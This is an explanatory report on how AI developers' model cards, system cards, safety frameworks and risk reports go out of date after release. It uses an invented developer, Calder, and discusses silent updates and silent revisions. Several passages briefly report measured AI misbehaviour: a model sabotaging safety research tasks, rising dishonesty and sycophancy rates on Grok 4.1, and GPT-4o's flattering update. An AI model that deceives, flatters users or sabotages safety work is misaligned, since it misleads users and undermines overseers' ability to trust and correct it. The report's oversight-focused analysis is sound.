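# Keeping AI safety documents and commitments current after a model is released

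## What AI developers publish about safety, and how it goes out of date

AI developers, the companies that build and sell large AI models, publish documents describing how they tested a model, what people should and should not use it for, and what they would do if a future model turned out to be dangerous. Most of these documents appear on or near the day a model launches. Afterwards, the company keeps changing the model, outsiders keep learning more about it, and managers revise the policies under which they approved it. The company may or may not update the documents to reflect this, and readers outside the company often cannot tell whether it has.

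AI developers publish safety information in model cards, system cards, safety frameworks, safety pages and public commitments. A model card or system card covers a single model, while the other three apply to the whole company and continue to apply after a launch.

### Documents about one model

The model card came first. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should include a one- to two-page record of its intended use, test results and limits. Companies had been selling face-recognition systems with undocumented errors, which came to light only when people whom the systems misread complained. The proposed card lists the model's date and version so that readers can match a known bug to the right version. Mitchell and colleagues expected its readers to include engineers choosing a model, officials, and people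 affected by a model's decisions, who might use the card to seek redress.

Whoever releases the model writes the card, so its accuracy depends on the writer's integrity, as Mitchell and colleagues conceded. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 cards that were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in October 2022. About three quarters had a section on training, but only 17.4 percent had one on limitations and 15.4 percent had one on evaluation, the sections an outsider would most want.

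A system card is the longer report that large developers now publish for their main models. It covers the model as customers receive it, including filters and other safeguards outside the model. Readers need information about both the model and its safeguards to judge the product accurately, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) shows. OpenAI ran its tests for disallowed content without those safeguards, and the model did significantly worse than its predecessor on gore and sexual content. The same card describes a further safeguard, outside the model, meant to keep graphic erotic material from users.

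Developers don't name these reports consistently, and Google and xAI publish similar ones as "model cards". The reports also vary greatly in length. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of nine companies that sell access to their own models, puts OpenAI's card for GPT-5 at forty pages and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 at more than two hundred. Regulators, researchers and businesses that build on a model use these reports as evidence of how it behaves, which is sound only if the current model is the one the company tested.

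### Documents that bind the company

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on how it will test its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. The policy also covers models the developer has not built yet.

Anthropic (2023) published the earliest of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It credited the idea to ARC Evals, a research group now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out what such a policy should contain: the test results that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections the company needs, its testing procedures, and its response if protections fall short, which might mean a pause. The policy should also give outsiders some way to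 hold the company to these commitments, and as part of this METR asked that changes to the policy not be "rushed or opaque". By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with such a policy, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All twelve policies had some provision for updates.

People outside the company read its framework to learn what it has promised. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these documents change, lists regulators, auditors and the public as the frameworks' readers, and notes that the European Union and California now give the text some legal force.

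A safety page is a page on a developer's website that describes its safety practices in general. Developers write these pages for anyone who wants to know their current practices, such as prospective customers. OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub has more data than most, with test results for several models on matters such as harmful content and invented facts. OpenAI promised to update the hub periodically and contrasted it with its system cards, which give results "at launch", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. The hub holds only some of the company's results, as OpenAI acknowledged in a statement included in Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*.

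A public commitment is a published promise about future conduct. A company may make one alone or with other companies or governments. In May 2024, for example, sixteen companies agreed in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. A government relies heavily on such a promise if it accepts one when it could have written a rule instead.

Frameworks and commitments overlap, which makes it unclear what a developer has promised. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) made "a public commitment to a concrete framework" and added that the framework would evolve. A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the same policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. These promises differ because a company can keep its promise to maintain an evolving framework while deleting the limit that readers thought it had promised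 to respect.

### Six months in the life of an invented model

Suppose a developer, Calder, launches a model named Tern on 1 March and publishes a system card with the test results the same day. Calder's safety framework, then in version 1.2, requires a new round of danger tests every three months, and its safety page repeats this requirement. Calder also promises to publish, by the end of June, an outside laboratory's report on whether Tern could help someone make a biological weapon.

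In April and May, Calder makes two changes to Tern and announces neither. Customers reach Tern through an alias, a stable name that the provider can point to different snapshots, which are fixed versions of the model with their own identifiers. Calder trains a slightly faster snapshot and points the alias at it. Then it loosens the filter that blocks questions about chemistry, because paying customers had complained of false alarms. Everything in the system card is still true of the March snapshot, but customers who use the alias no longer get that snapshot.

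Abraham and Bucknall sort changes like these by where they occur. Some alter the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Others alter the system around the model: the standing instructions it receives with every conversation, the safety filters, the search tools, or the routing that decides which model answers a request. A model can also behave differently in a company's chatbot than through its API, the connection that other firms' software uses to reach the model. Abraham and Bucknall argue that current governance rules deal mainly with the weights, while many of the changes happen elsewhere.

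In June, Tern is unchanged, but two new findings affect its card. A university group publishes a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's refusals about half the time. The same week, a Calder engineer finds a scoring error and learns that the refusal rate is 91 percent, not the 97 percent on the card. The card is now incomplete because it doesn't cover the new attack, and the scoring error means it was already wrong on 1 March, though nobody knew it then.

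Developers sometimes publish corrections and updated scores for an older model in the card for a newer one. According to Abraham and Bucknall, xAI used its Grok 4.1 card to correct an error in its earlier reporting. In its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI compared the new model with the latest versions of its older ones and warned that the older models' scores might differ slightly from those it gave at launch. It had also rescored the older models on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, after changing how it runs the test. Someone who reads only an older model's original card may therefore miss its most recent scores.

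In July, Calder replaces version 1.2 of its framework with version 1.3, which requires danger tests every six months instead of every three. The March system card links to the framework's web address, which now shows version 1.3, so anyone who follows the link in August will judge the March decision by rules adopted in July. Naming the version in the card avoids this, as OpenAI did when it identified its card for o3 and o4-mini as the first under Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. Nobody at Calder has updated the safety page, which still gives the old three-month schedule.

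On 1 September the outside laboratory's report has still not appeared. Comparing every old version of Calder's documents with every new one would not reveal this, because the report never existed. Only someone who had written down the June deadline would notice. The list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes six organisations, including Mistral AI, that had agreed to the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework when METR compiled it. Developers also make such promises inside other documents. When Anthropic announced its 2023 policy, it committed to writing the safeguards for its fourth risk level before any of its models reached the third.

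### Dated records and standing claims

A test report records what a company found by a certain date, and part of its value comes from staying unchanged, so Calder did not necessarily need to keep rewriting its March card. If Calder replaced the March figures with June ones, nobody could check whether the decision to launch was reasonable given what Calder knew at the time. Zhu uses the same distinction to choose what to study, including safety frameworks but excluding model and system cards because cards "report point-in-time implementation".

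A report left unchanged after publication is useful only if readers can see what it covers and what has replaced it. To show what it covers, the report needs a date and the exact model snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall found that most companies name only a product family such as GPT-5, which includes a series of changing versions, whereas an identifier like gpt-5-2025-08-07 would specify one. A line at the top of the old card linking to the correction or the newer card would usually be enough to show what has replaced it.

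A developer can update a model card and still keep the earlier results. Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed model cards, wanted developers to update the card with each new release, and Liang and colleagues count frequent updating among the advantages of cards over academic papers. Mitchell and colleagues' example card, for a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity, shows results for version 1 next to results for version 5. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 treated them more equitably. Keeping both sets of results is easy enough with a short card (a Hugging Face employee who wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models needed about 40 minutes for each). With a two-hundred-page system card, it is probably more practical to publish an addendum, a separate document that adds to the card and leaves the original text unchanged.

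Frameworks and safety pages make claims about the present for as long as they stay online. Anyone who reads in August that Calder tests its models every three months will assume it still does. Zhu's study also reads frameworks this way, and grades a present-tense description of practice as the strongest kind of commitment, equal to one that uses "must". Once a developer changes its practice, leaving the old description in place is therefore a fault.

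Changing a safety policy is not wrong in itself. Anthropic called its 2023 policy an "early iteration" and expected to correct it quickly, which was reasonable when nobody had written such a policy before. But readers can fairly ask developers to make changes visible. METR did this on a small scale when it edited a 2023 page a month after publishing it. It added the date of the edit, a link to the original version, and a footnote identifying a paragraph it had rewritten and explaining why.

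The wording of a public commitment should stay fixed, since it is what the company promised, but the company has to update its account of whether it has kept that promise.

### Silent updates and silent revisions

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects the behaviour users see and that the provider has not publicly disclosed. The change can be to the model or to the system around it, so a new safety filter can qualify even when the model's weights stay the same.

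Zhu uses the term "silent revision" for a material change to a commitment in a safety framework that the developer does not identify in its own account of the revision. That account might be a changelog, an announcement or a redline, which is a copy with every added or removed word marked. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how strongly the wording binds them, what they must disclose or what consequence follows.

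| | Silent update | Silent revision |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The deployed model or its surrounding system | A commitment in a safety framework |
| What the public still sees | The same model name and the same card | A new version of the framework |
| What the developer leaves out | Any public notice of the change | That change, in its own account of the revision |
| How an outsider could find it | Test the model repeatedly and compare its behaviour | Compare the old and new texts line by line |
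| Calder's case | The looser chemistry filter in May | The move from three months to six in July, if Calder's announcement omits it |

After a silent revision, the new text is public, so a reader who kept the old version can find every change by comparing the two. A silent update may leave outsiders with no text to compare, only a model whose answers seem slightly different from last month's. Neither term implies an intent to hide anything. Zhu found that 64 percent of material changes were silent on a strict reading, but treats silence as a property of the public record and draws no conclusion about motive.

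A change to a document can also hide a change to the model. If Calder loosens its filter in May and deletes the sentence about that filter from its framework in July, an auditor who compares the current model with the current framework in August will find that they match.

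## Updating safety pages, model cards and system cards after launch

In June, Calder learned that Tern's true refusal rate was 91 percent, not the 97 percent given in the model's system card. Calder can edit the card in place, publish an addendum, mention the correction in the card for its next model, or wait for a periodic report on all its models. All four would publish the correct figure, but they differ in how much a reader a year later could learn about what Calder believed in March and when it found the mistake.

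| Route | What Calder publishes | What a reader can work out a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Edit in place without notice | The same card, with 91 where 97 used to be | Only the new figure, unless somebody kept a copy of the old card |
| Edit in place with a date and changelog | The same card, plus a note of what changed and when | When the figure changed, and the old figure if the note includes it |
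| Addendum | A separate, dated document with the new figure | Both figures and both dates, if the reader finds the addendum |
| Card for the next model | A new card that mentions the old error | That the old figure was wrong, if the reader thinks to open another model's card |
| Periodic report | A company-wide report that also reviews earlier ones | How Calder's overall judgement of the risk changed, and perhaps why |

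### Editing in place

When a developer edits a web page, the new text replaces the old, so readers can recover the old text only if somebody saved it. A few outside services save these earlier versions. One of them, ConductAtlas, recorded in *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026) that OpenAI removed three sentences from its safety page and changed three others sometime between 12 and 24 May 2026. The removed sentences were about safety testing and feedback from real use. ConductAtlas concluded that the shorter text described much the same practices.

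In August, OpenAI refreshed the page's reading list. Judging by the older copy that ConductAtlas saved, the newest article had been a September 2025 notice about parental controls. The refreshed list had articles from March to August 2026. But the page's list of system cards, apparently ordered from newest to oldest, still began with GPT-5.3-Codex, although OpenAI had published a card for GPT-5.5 in April. Readers who suspected that there were newer cards could easily find them through a link to OpenAI's full index just above the list. In September, according to ConductAtlas, OpenAI hid several of the listed cards and added a "Load more" button.

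Anthropic's page on its Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a company can edit a page without losing its history. The page gives the date of the last update at the top, lists changes under dated headings, and links to every version of the policy since 2023. The log also shows that in March 2026 Anthropic posted a revised policy on how staff can report violations, which it had already released internally in February. Older entries keep their original wording, so one from October 2024 still describes safeguards against misuse that Anthropic's teams "are currently developing", though the company deployed models with such safeguards in May 2025. The entry is still accurate as a record of the plans at the time, but without its date that sentence would now be false.

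Developers also edit system cards in place. xAI published a card for Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026 and revised it five days later. The changelog in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists corrected results on four tests, including one on self-harm and one called MASK, which measures whether a model lies under pressure. It omits the old figures, so readers of the revised card can't tell how large the errors were or whether they had made the model look safer than it was. The changelog also has an entry for "clarity updates to prose and figures", which could cover almost any rewording.

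OpenAI published its GPT-5.5 card on 23 April 2026 and added to it the next day. According to a dated note captured by ConductAtlas, the addition concerns safeguards for customers who use the model through the API. The note does not show which sentences are new.

Counting edits is a poor way to judge upkeep, because many edits have nothing to do with safety. On 19 August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out, ConductAtlas logged an update to the web page for the model's system card. OpenAI had replaced links to three articles with links to two newer ones and had not changed the wording on biological risk. The July changes that ConductAtlas logged to the GPT-5.5 page were similar. ConductAtlas also seems to track the web page that introduces each card, not the card itself, which is a separate document, so its log could miss a change to the test results.

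### Adding an addendum: GPT-5 and sensitive conversations

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It noted in the system card that it was still working on better tests for conversations with people in mental or emotional distress. On 3 October it changed ChatGPT's default model to handle such conversations better, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It published the changed model's test results 24 days later, on 27 October, in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

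OpenAI ran the same tests on two versions of the default model, one from 15 August and the one it deployed on 3 October. For most of the tests, another language model graded each answer, and the score is the share of answers without content that OpenAI's policies forbid. Two of the test sets didn't exist when the August version launched, so OpenAI ran them on that version later. The mental health set covers conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional reliance set covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

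| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new test) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| Factual questions, accuracy | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Factual questions, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.52 |

This addendum is useful because OpenAI retrospectively tested the August version. If it had tested only the October version, readers would have seen a mental health score of 0.926 without knowing how badly the earlier model had done. The addendum gives them information that was missing from the August model's own card, which still shows what OpenAI reported at launch.

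The low August scores come from test sets that OpenAI built around cases its existing models handled badly, and OpenAI warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A score of 0.273 therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandled three quarters of its conversations with people in distress. Tests built from an old model's failures also tend to overstate how much its replacement has improved. OpenAI estimated a 65 to 80 percent reduction in responses that fell short of what it wanted, while failures on the two new test sets fell by about 90 and 95 percent.

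Scores improved in twelve of the thirteen categories of forbidden content but got slightly worse for extremism. On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, the October version answered correctly slightly less often and made things up slightly more often. OpenAI published these results without comment. The differences are small and may be noise, but readers can see them only because OpenAI reran the older tests along with the new ones.

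Following the model from its launch on 7 August is harder. The comparison starts with a version that OpenAI released eight days later, and there is no score on the new tests for the launch version. The names also change. In OpenAI's August card, the successor to GPT-4o is "gpt-5-main", while in the addendum ChatGPT's default model is "GPT-5 Instant" and its two versions are "gpt-5-aug-15" and "gpt-5-oct-3". Readers have to work out that these labels belong to the same line of models.

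Readers also have to find out that an addendum exists. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it documented the new models in another addendum to the GPT-5 card and explained there that the two tests from October were now part of its standard set. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about new models in detail, had missed the October addendum for about two weeks and noticed it only because the November one referred to it. Few customers follow these documents as closely as he does. He also complained that OpenAI reveals very little about what the tests contain beyond the names of the categories.

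OpenAI still publishes addenda regularly, but it uses the word both for updates to existing models and for separately named models. Its index of safety documents, *Deployment safety*, lists an addendum for a 29 October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna and an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card that covers GPT-6.1 Terra. A customer therefore can't tell from the word "addendum" whether the model they already use has changed or OpenAI has released another one.

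### Correcting an old card in a new one

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) includes a correction about a test of how often the company's models refuse harmful requests. The test uses several thousand prompts in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI realised that the results in its previous cards came from the English prompts alone.

The Grok 4.1 card has results for all six languages. The model answered 7 percent of the harmful requests when it reasoned before responding and 5 percent when it didn't. xAI warned that these figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones, but it didn't publish a corrected figure for Grok 4. Outside readers therefore can't tell from the card whether Grok 4.1 refuses more or fewer harmful requests than Grok 4 did, or how Grok 4 responded to requests in Arabic or Russian.

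Rerunning the test on Grok 4 would have solved this. xAI did compare the two models on other tests in the same card. The rate of dishonest answers on MASK rose from 43 percent for Grok 4 to 49 percent for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1. The rate of sycophancy, which here means going along with a user's wrong suggestion, rose from 7 to 19 percent. If the card had listed only the new model's scores, readers would have had to look up the old card to learn that both rates had risen.

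The error probably affected the cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, since xAI took the refusal test from them. The Grok 4 card's file name is dated 20 August 2025, and the correction came on 17 November, so the wrong results had probably been public for almost three months. xAI handled the errors in its Grok 4.6 card better, correcting them within a week in the same card.

A new card can also leave out information that older cards included. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four of the company's earlier cards. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes material from the tests and inflates its scores. Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than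 OpenAI or Google. A reader would have to compare the new card with older ones to notice the omission.

The researchers at Simula also thought the card made worse safety results easy to overlook by presenting them quietly, under a reassuring headline. One such result came from Britain's AI safety institute, which found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The researchers saw similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. If new cards are the only updates a developer publishes, customers deciding whether to switch models need the card to state plainly what has got worse.

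### Reporting on a schedule

Safety documents tied to model launches can become outdated between releases, because a safeguard can fail or new evidence can appear months before the next model comes out. Anthropic tries to address this with its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, whether or not there is a new model.

Anthropic first tried a risk report in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the models deployed that summer would take harmful actions of their own accord, and described the exercise as practice for future obligations. Anthropic made Risk Reports a requirement when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. In the same rewrite, it dropped its commitment to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did.

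Under the July 2026 version of the policy, each report has a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every model that the public could use on that date, plus some that only Anthropic's staff can use. If a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy departures from it, generally in the next report. In each report, Anthropic must also revisit certain decisions it has made since the last one to use models internally, and discuss whether they still look reasonable given what it has learned.

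So far the reports have appeared on time. The first came out in February 2026 under the new policy, which took effect on 24 February. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) counts the 14 August report as the second, which puts it just inside the six-month limit. That report's coverage date was 15 July, 30 days before publication. Under the six-month limit, the third is due by mid-February 2027.

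In its August report, Anthropic corrected its earlier verdict. The company has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains that these filters didn't run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so the exchanges didn't go through Anthropic's usual review processes.

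In February, while the filters were still off, Anthropic rated the risk from its models in this area as very low, without considering the feedback platforms. In August it wrote that the February risk had been low, one step higher. Anthropic searched the conversations, found no clearly concerning misuse, and judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real-world risk. But it also concluded that it was now more likely to have other undiscovered problems of this kind.

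Both ratings and the reason for the change are public, so later readers can see that in February the company had overlooked a whole group of users.

The schedule also causes delay. The filters were back on in April, but the report that described the gap didn't come out until August. Anthropic's policy requires separate updates between reports only when it has a model that is significantly more capable or more dangerous than those it has already analysed. It doesn't require them when safeguards fail. Under these rules, a company could discover such a failure the day after publishing a report and wait six months to disclose it.

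In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, from very low to low. It attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, though it thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of very low.

A deadline can force a company to publish before it has finished. Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 review a draft of the report against internal documents and messages. According to The Next Web, one of the model's criticisms was that a section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic published the criticisms, called them fair, and conceded that two would have been worth addressing in greater detail if it had had more time. Publishing on time with the criticisms included is still more useful to readers than publishing late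 or leaving them out.

Periodic reports can also change after publication. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about whether Anthropic's models could automate research and development. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it published one review of the text it had received and another that anticipated the changes, and recommended that people read the original review. That review will remain as a record of what the report got wrong, even if Anthropic revises the report.

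OpenAI promised to keep its Safety Evaluations Hub current but set no timetable, so nobody can tell when an update is late. Anyone can check whether Anthropic has met its six-month deadline.

### How often developers update their documents

Finding examples of developers updating documents is much easier than establishing how often they do it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) says that major capability updates, changes in training and safety interventions "rarely trigger corresponding updates" to a model's documentation. That may well be true, but the claim appears in the paper's introduction without data or a citation, and the study wasn't designed to test it.

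Mamirov and colleagues scored the public documentation of 50 models. For each topic, such as jailbreaks or training data, three language models searched the evidence and voted on whether the developer had covered it in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. The researchers describe the results as static snapshots and leave tracking across versions to future work. Their scale gives 3.5 of its 100 points for the model's version, release date and progression of versions, so a developer could score very well with a card that was a year out of date.

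Across the cards they examined, they found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone. This makes it hard to compare cards automatically and spot what has changed.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known scoring of this kind, has a similar limitation. According to Mamirov and colleagues, its May 2024 edition relied on information that the developers supplied themselves. Such a score measures how much a company disclosed when the researchers asked, so a company can score well and then let its documents go out of date.

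*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 376, about three quarters, had fields specific to safety. The researchers looked for safety-related keywords from a list based on a US government risk framework. This is a generous test because many cards contain only a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content".

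These figures look much better than Liang and colleagues' 2022 figures, but the two studies can't show a trend. Liang and colleagues included the cards of obscure models, and they looked for sections, while Chae and colleagues looked for keywords.

Chae and colleagues also found almost no relationship between how often people downloaded a model and how much its card covered. The developer mattered more, with cards from Meta and Google containing more safety keywords than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. If popularity doesn't lead developers to write fuller cards, it probably doesn't do much to make them maintain those cards either, though the study didn't cover when cards were last edited. Hugging Face keeps the edit history of each model's files, including its card, so a researcher could check how often developers updated a card after changing the model.

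## When the deployed model changes but its documents do not

In May, Calder pointed the Tern alias to a faster snapshot and loosened the chemistry filter without announcing either change. Real developers make both kinds of change, along with several others.

### What can change under one name

The most obvious thing that can change is the model's weights. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the Chinese developer replaced the preview version of its V4 Flash model on 31 July 2026. The new version had the same architecture and size but had gone through a new round of post-training, the stage that shapes how a model responds to people. Customers still used it under the name deepseek-v4-flash. In April 2025, an OpenAI training update made GPT-4o much more flattering to ChatGPT users. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, and the model's name stayed the same throughout. Ristea and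 Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that researchers who had tested GPT-4o days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied.

A company can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which modified prompts for xAI's chatbot Grok went live because of rogue employees or bad updates. The paper also cites faults in Anthropic's servers that degraded Claude's answers that year. The faults took weeks to detect and, at their peak, affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

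Safety classifiers, the filters that screen requests and answers, can differ between two companies selling the same model. Microsoft's Azure service by default applies content filters that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so GPT-5 may behave differently depending on where a customer buys it. If a model looks things up before answering, a change to its search tool will change its answers.

A change in numerical precision is harder to notice. A company can save memory and money by rounding a model's weights, a process called quantization, but this can make the model's answers worse. Of the seven hosting companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study, only Together AI discloses the precision of each model it serves. Together AI and Groq both offer OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, but only Together AI tells customers how heavily it has rounded the model. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint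 Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) monitored one model at several hosts and found that its behaviour was much more stable at some than at others.

Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model identifier will never change. The promise does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the software that picks each word from the model's predictions, and Anthropic warns that updates to these occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. A system card's description of the safety classifiers can therefore become outdated even though the weights have not changed.

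### One name, eleven models

A company can repeatedly change the model it offers under a single name. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases behind DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat over nineteen months. DeepSeek added an eleventh in April 2026, when it also announced that it would discontinue the name on 24 July.

| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat | What DeepSeek's log reports about it |
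|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Follows instructions better |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Better reasoning and role play |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Merges the chat and coding models |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Higher scores in mathematics and coding |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | A link to the release announcement |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Better reasoning, web design and Chinese writing |
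| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model for quick answers and long reasoning |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Only which mode the name refers to |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | Only which mode the name refers to |
| 24 April 2026 | V4 Flash (preview) | Only which mode the name refers to, and when it will end |

An application set up in May 2024 to call deepseek-chat would have been using V3.2 by the end of 2025 without any change to its code. One of the versions in between, V3.1-Terminus, was behind that name for only a week.

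DeepSeek published the version and date of each of these updates. It also gave customers some help in noticing when the model changed. In the sample code in DeepSeek's *V3.1-Terminus Comparison Testing*, a program requests deepseek-chat and the API returns the name deepseek-v3.1-terminus. DeepSeek kept that version at a temporary address marked as expiring on 15 October 2025, which gave customers about two weeks to compare it with its replacement.

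But none of the eleven log entries includes a refusal rate or any other safety result. A customer could learn from the log that the model had become better at mathematics, but not whether it had become easier to misuse.

A model name that looks like a fixed version may not be one. DeepSeek has served three different models as deepseek-v4-flash: the April preview, the retrained July version and, since 10 September, V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture. It described the last switch as a temporary measure for compatibility. In January, Together AI redirected the name of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different Mistral model with 14 billion parameters. Chauvin notes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that Together AI announced the switch publicly, though software using the old name would have kept running without any warning. A fixed version can also look like an alias.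 Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, but claude-sonnet-4-5, which has the same form, is an alias.

Ristea and Mavroudis precisely define the stability that these names lack. If r(i; c) is the system configuration that someone reaches by using the identifier i in circumstances c, such as a particular date, region and type of account, then the identifier is stable over a set of circumstances C if r(i; c) is the same for every c in C. A safety claim is "bound" to a system only if the identifier is stable over all the circumstances in which people will rely on the claim. According to DeepSeek's log, the model behind deepseek-chat stayed the same from 22 to 28 September 2025. A test from that week could be accurate, but by October it no longer described what customers were using.

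Regulators ran into this problem after reports in December 2025 that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis say it is still unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed as the fix.

### What nine companies disclose

Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard, published in August 2026, measures how much outsiders can find out about changes like these. It covers nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven services that host models from several developers. It scores the developers on 29 questions about version names, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the API, retirement of old models, safety tests, reproducibility, and whether outsiders can monitor the model. The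 maximum score is 37 points.

One person scored the companies, using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source and a passage for each score. Where a document had changed, the researchers consulted archived copies from one, three, six and twelve months earlier. A co-author then audited the evidence but did not rescore the companies, so the study does not measure how often two scorers would agree.

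| What the developer does | How many of the nine |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or versioned identifiers | 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Repeats and republishes safety tests on major releases | 6 |
| Documents an identifier that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 |
| Documents changes in an existing model's behaviour | 3 or 4 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in the changelog | 2 |
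| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1, partially |
| Lets an outsider match an API response to its safety evaluation | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 |

The uncertain figure comes from an inconsistency in the paper, which gives "four of nine" in words and 3/9 in the code beside them.

The companies were much better at announcing new models than at reporting changes to existing ones. Six rerun their safety tests for a major release, but Calder's looser chemistry filter was not a release, so such a policy would not have led to a new test. Only two companies would probably have mentioned the change to the filter in a changelog. Chatbot users get even less information than API users. Seven of the nine companies run a chatbot, and none of them discloses which dated snapshot it uses. Only Mistral includes chatbot updates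 in its developer changelog.

The average score was 16.4 points, or 44 percent of the maximum, with a range from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The ranking is less informative than the individual counts. Cohere came second with 22 points, but two questions didn't apply to it because it has no comparable chatbot, and it earned a slightly larger share of the points available to it than OpenAI did. Meta's API was open only to selected users for parts of the study, which limited what the researchers could check. The total also includes six questions about retiring old models, so a company can gain points for giving customers long notice even if it never mentions a change to its filters.

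DeepSeek and Mistral scored zero on all seven questions about safety evaluations. Outsiders therefore had a good record of deepseek-chat's version changes but no numerical safety results to go with it.

The zeros for all nine companies are probably the most reliable results. For each one, the researchers searched documentation, archived pages and system card appendices for a counterexample, and a single one would have refuted the claim.

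Six of the seven hosts scored three points on their separate set of four questions, and Fireworks AI scored two. Even when a host identifies its models clearly, its schedule for retiring them can differ from the developer's. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Someone who read only Anthropic's notices could easily have concluded that the model was no longer in use.

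### From the GPT-5 card to the GPT-5 API

Abraham and Bucknall call the connection between a published safety test and the model customers receive a "chain of custody". Their example is GPT-5, one of the best-documented models in their sample. Suppose an auditor finds a safety score in OpenAI's August 2025 system card and wants to know whether the score applies to the model a hospital's software is using.

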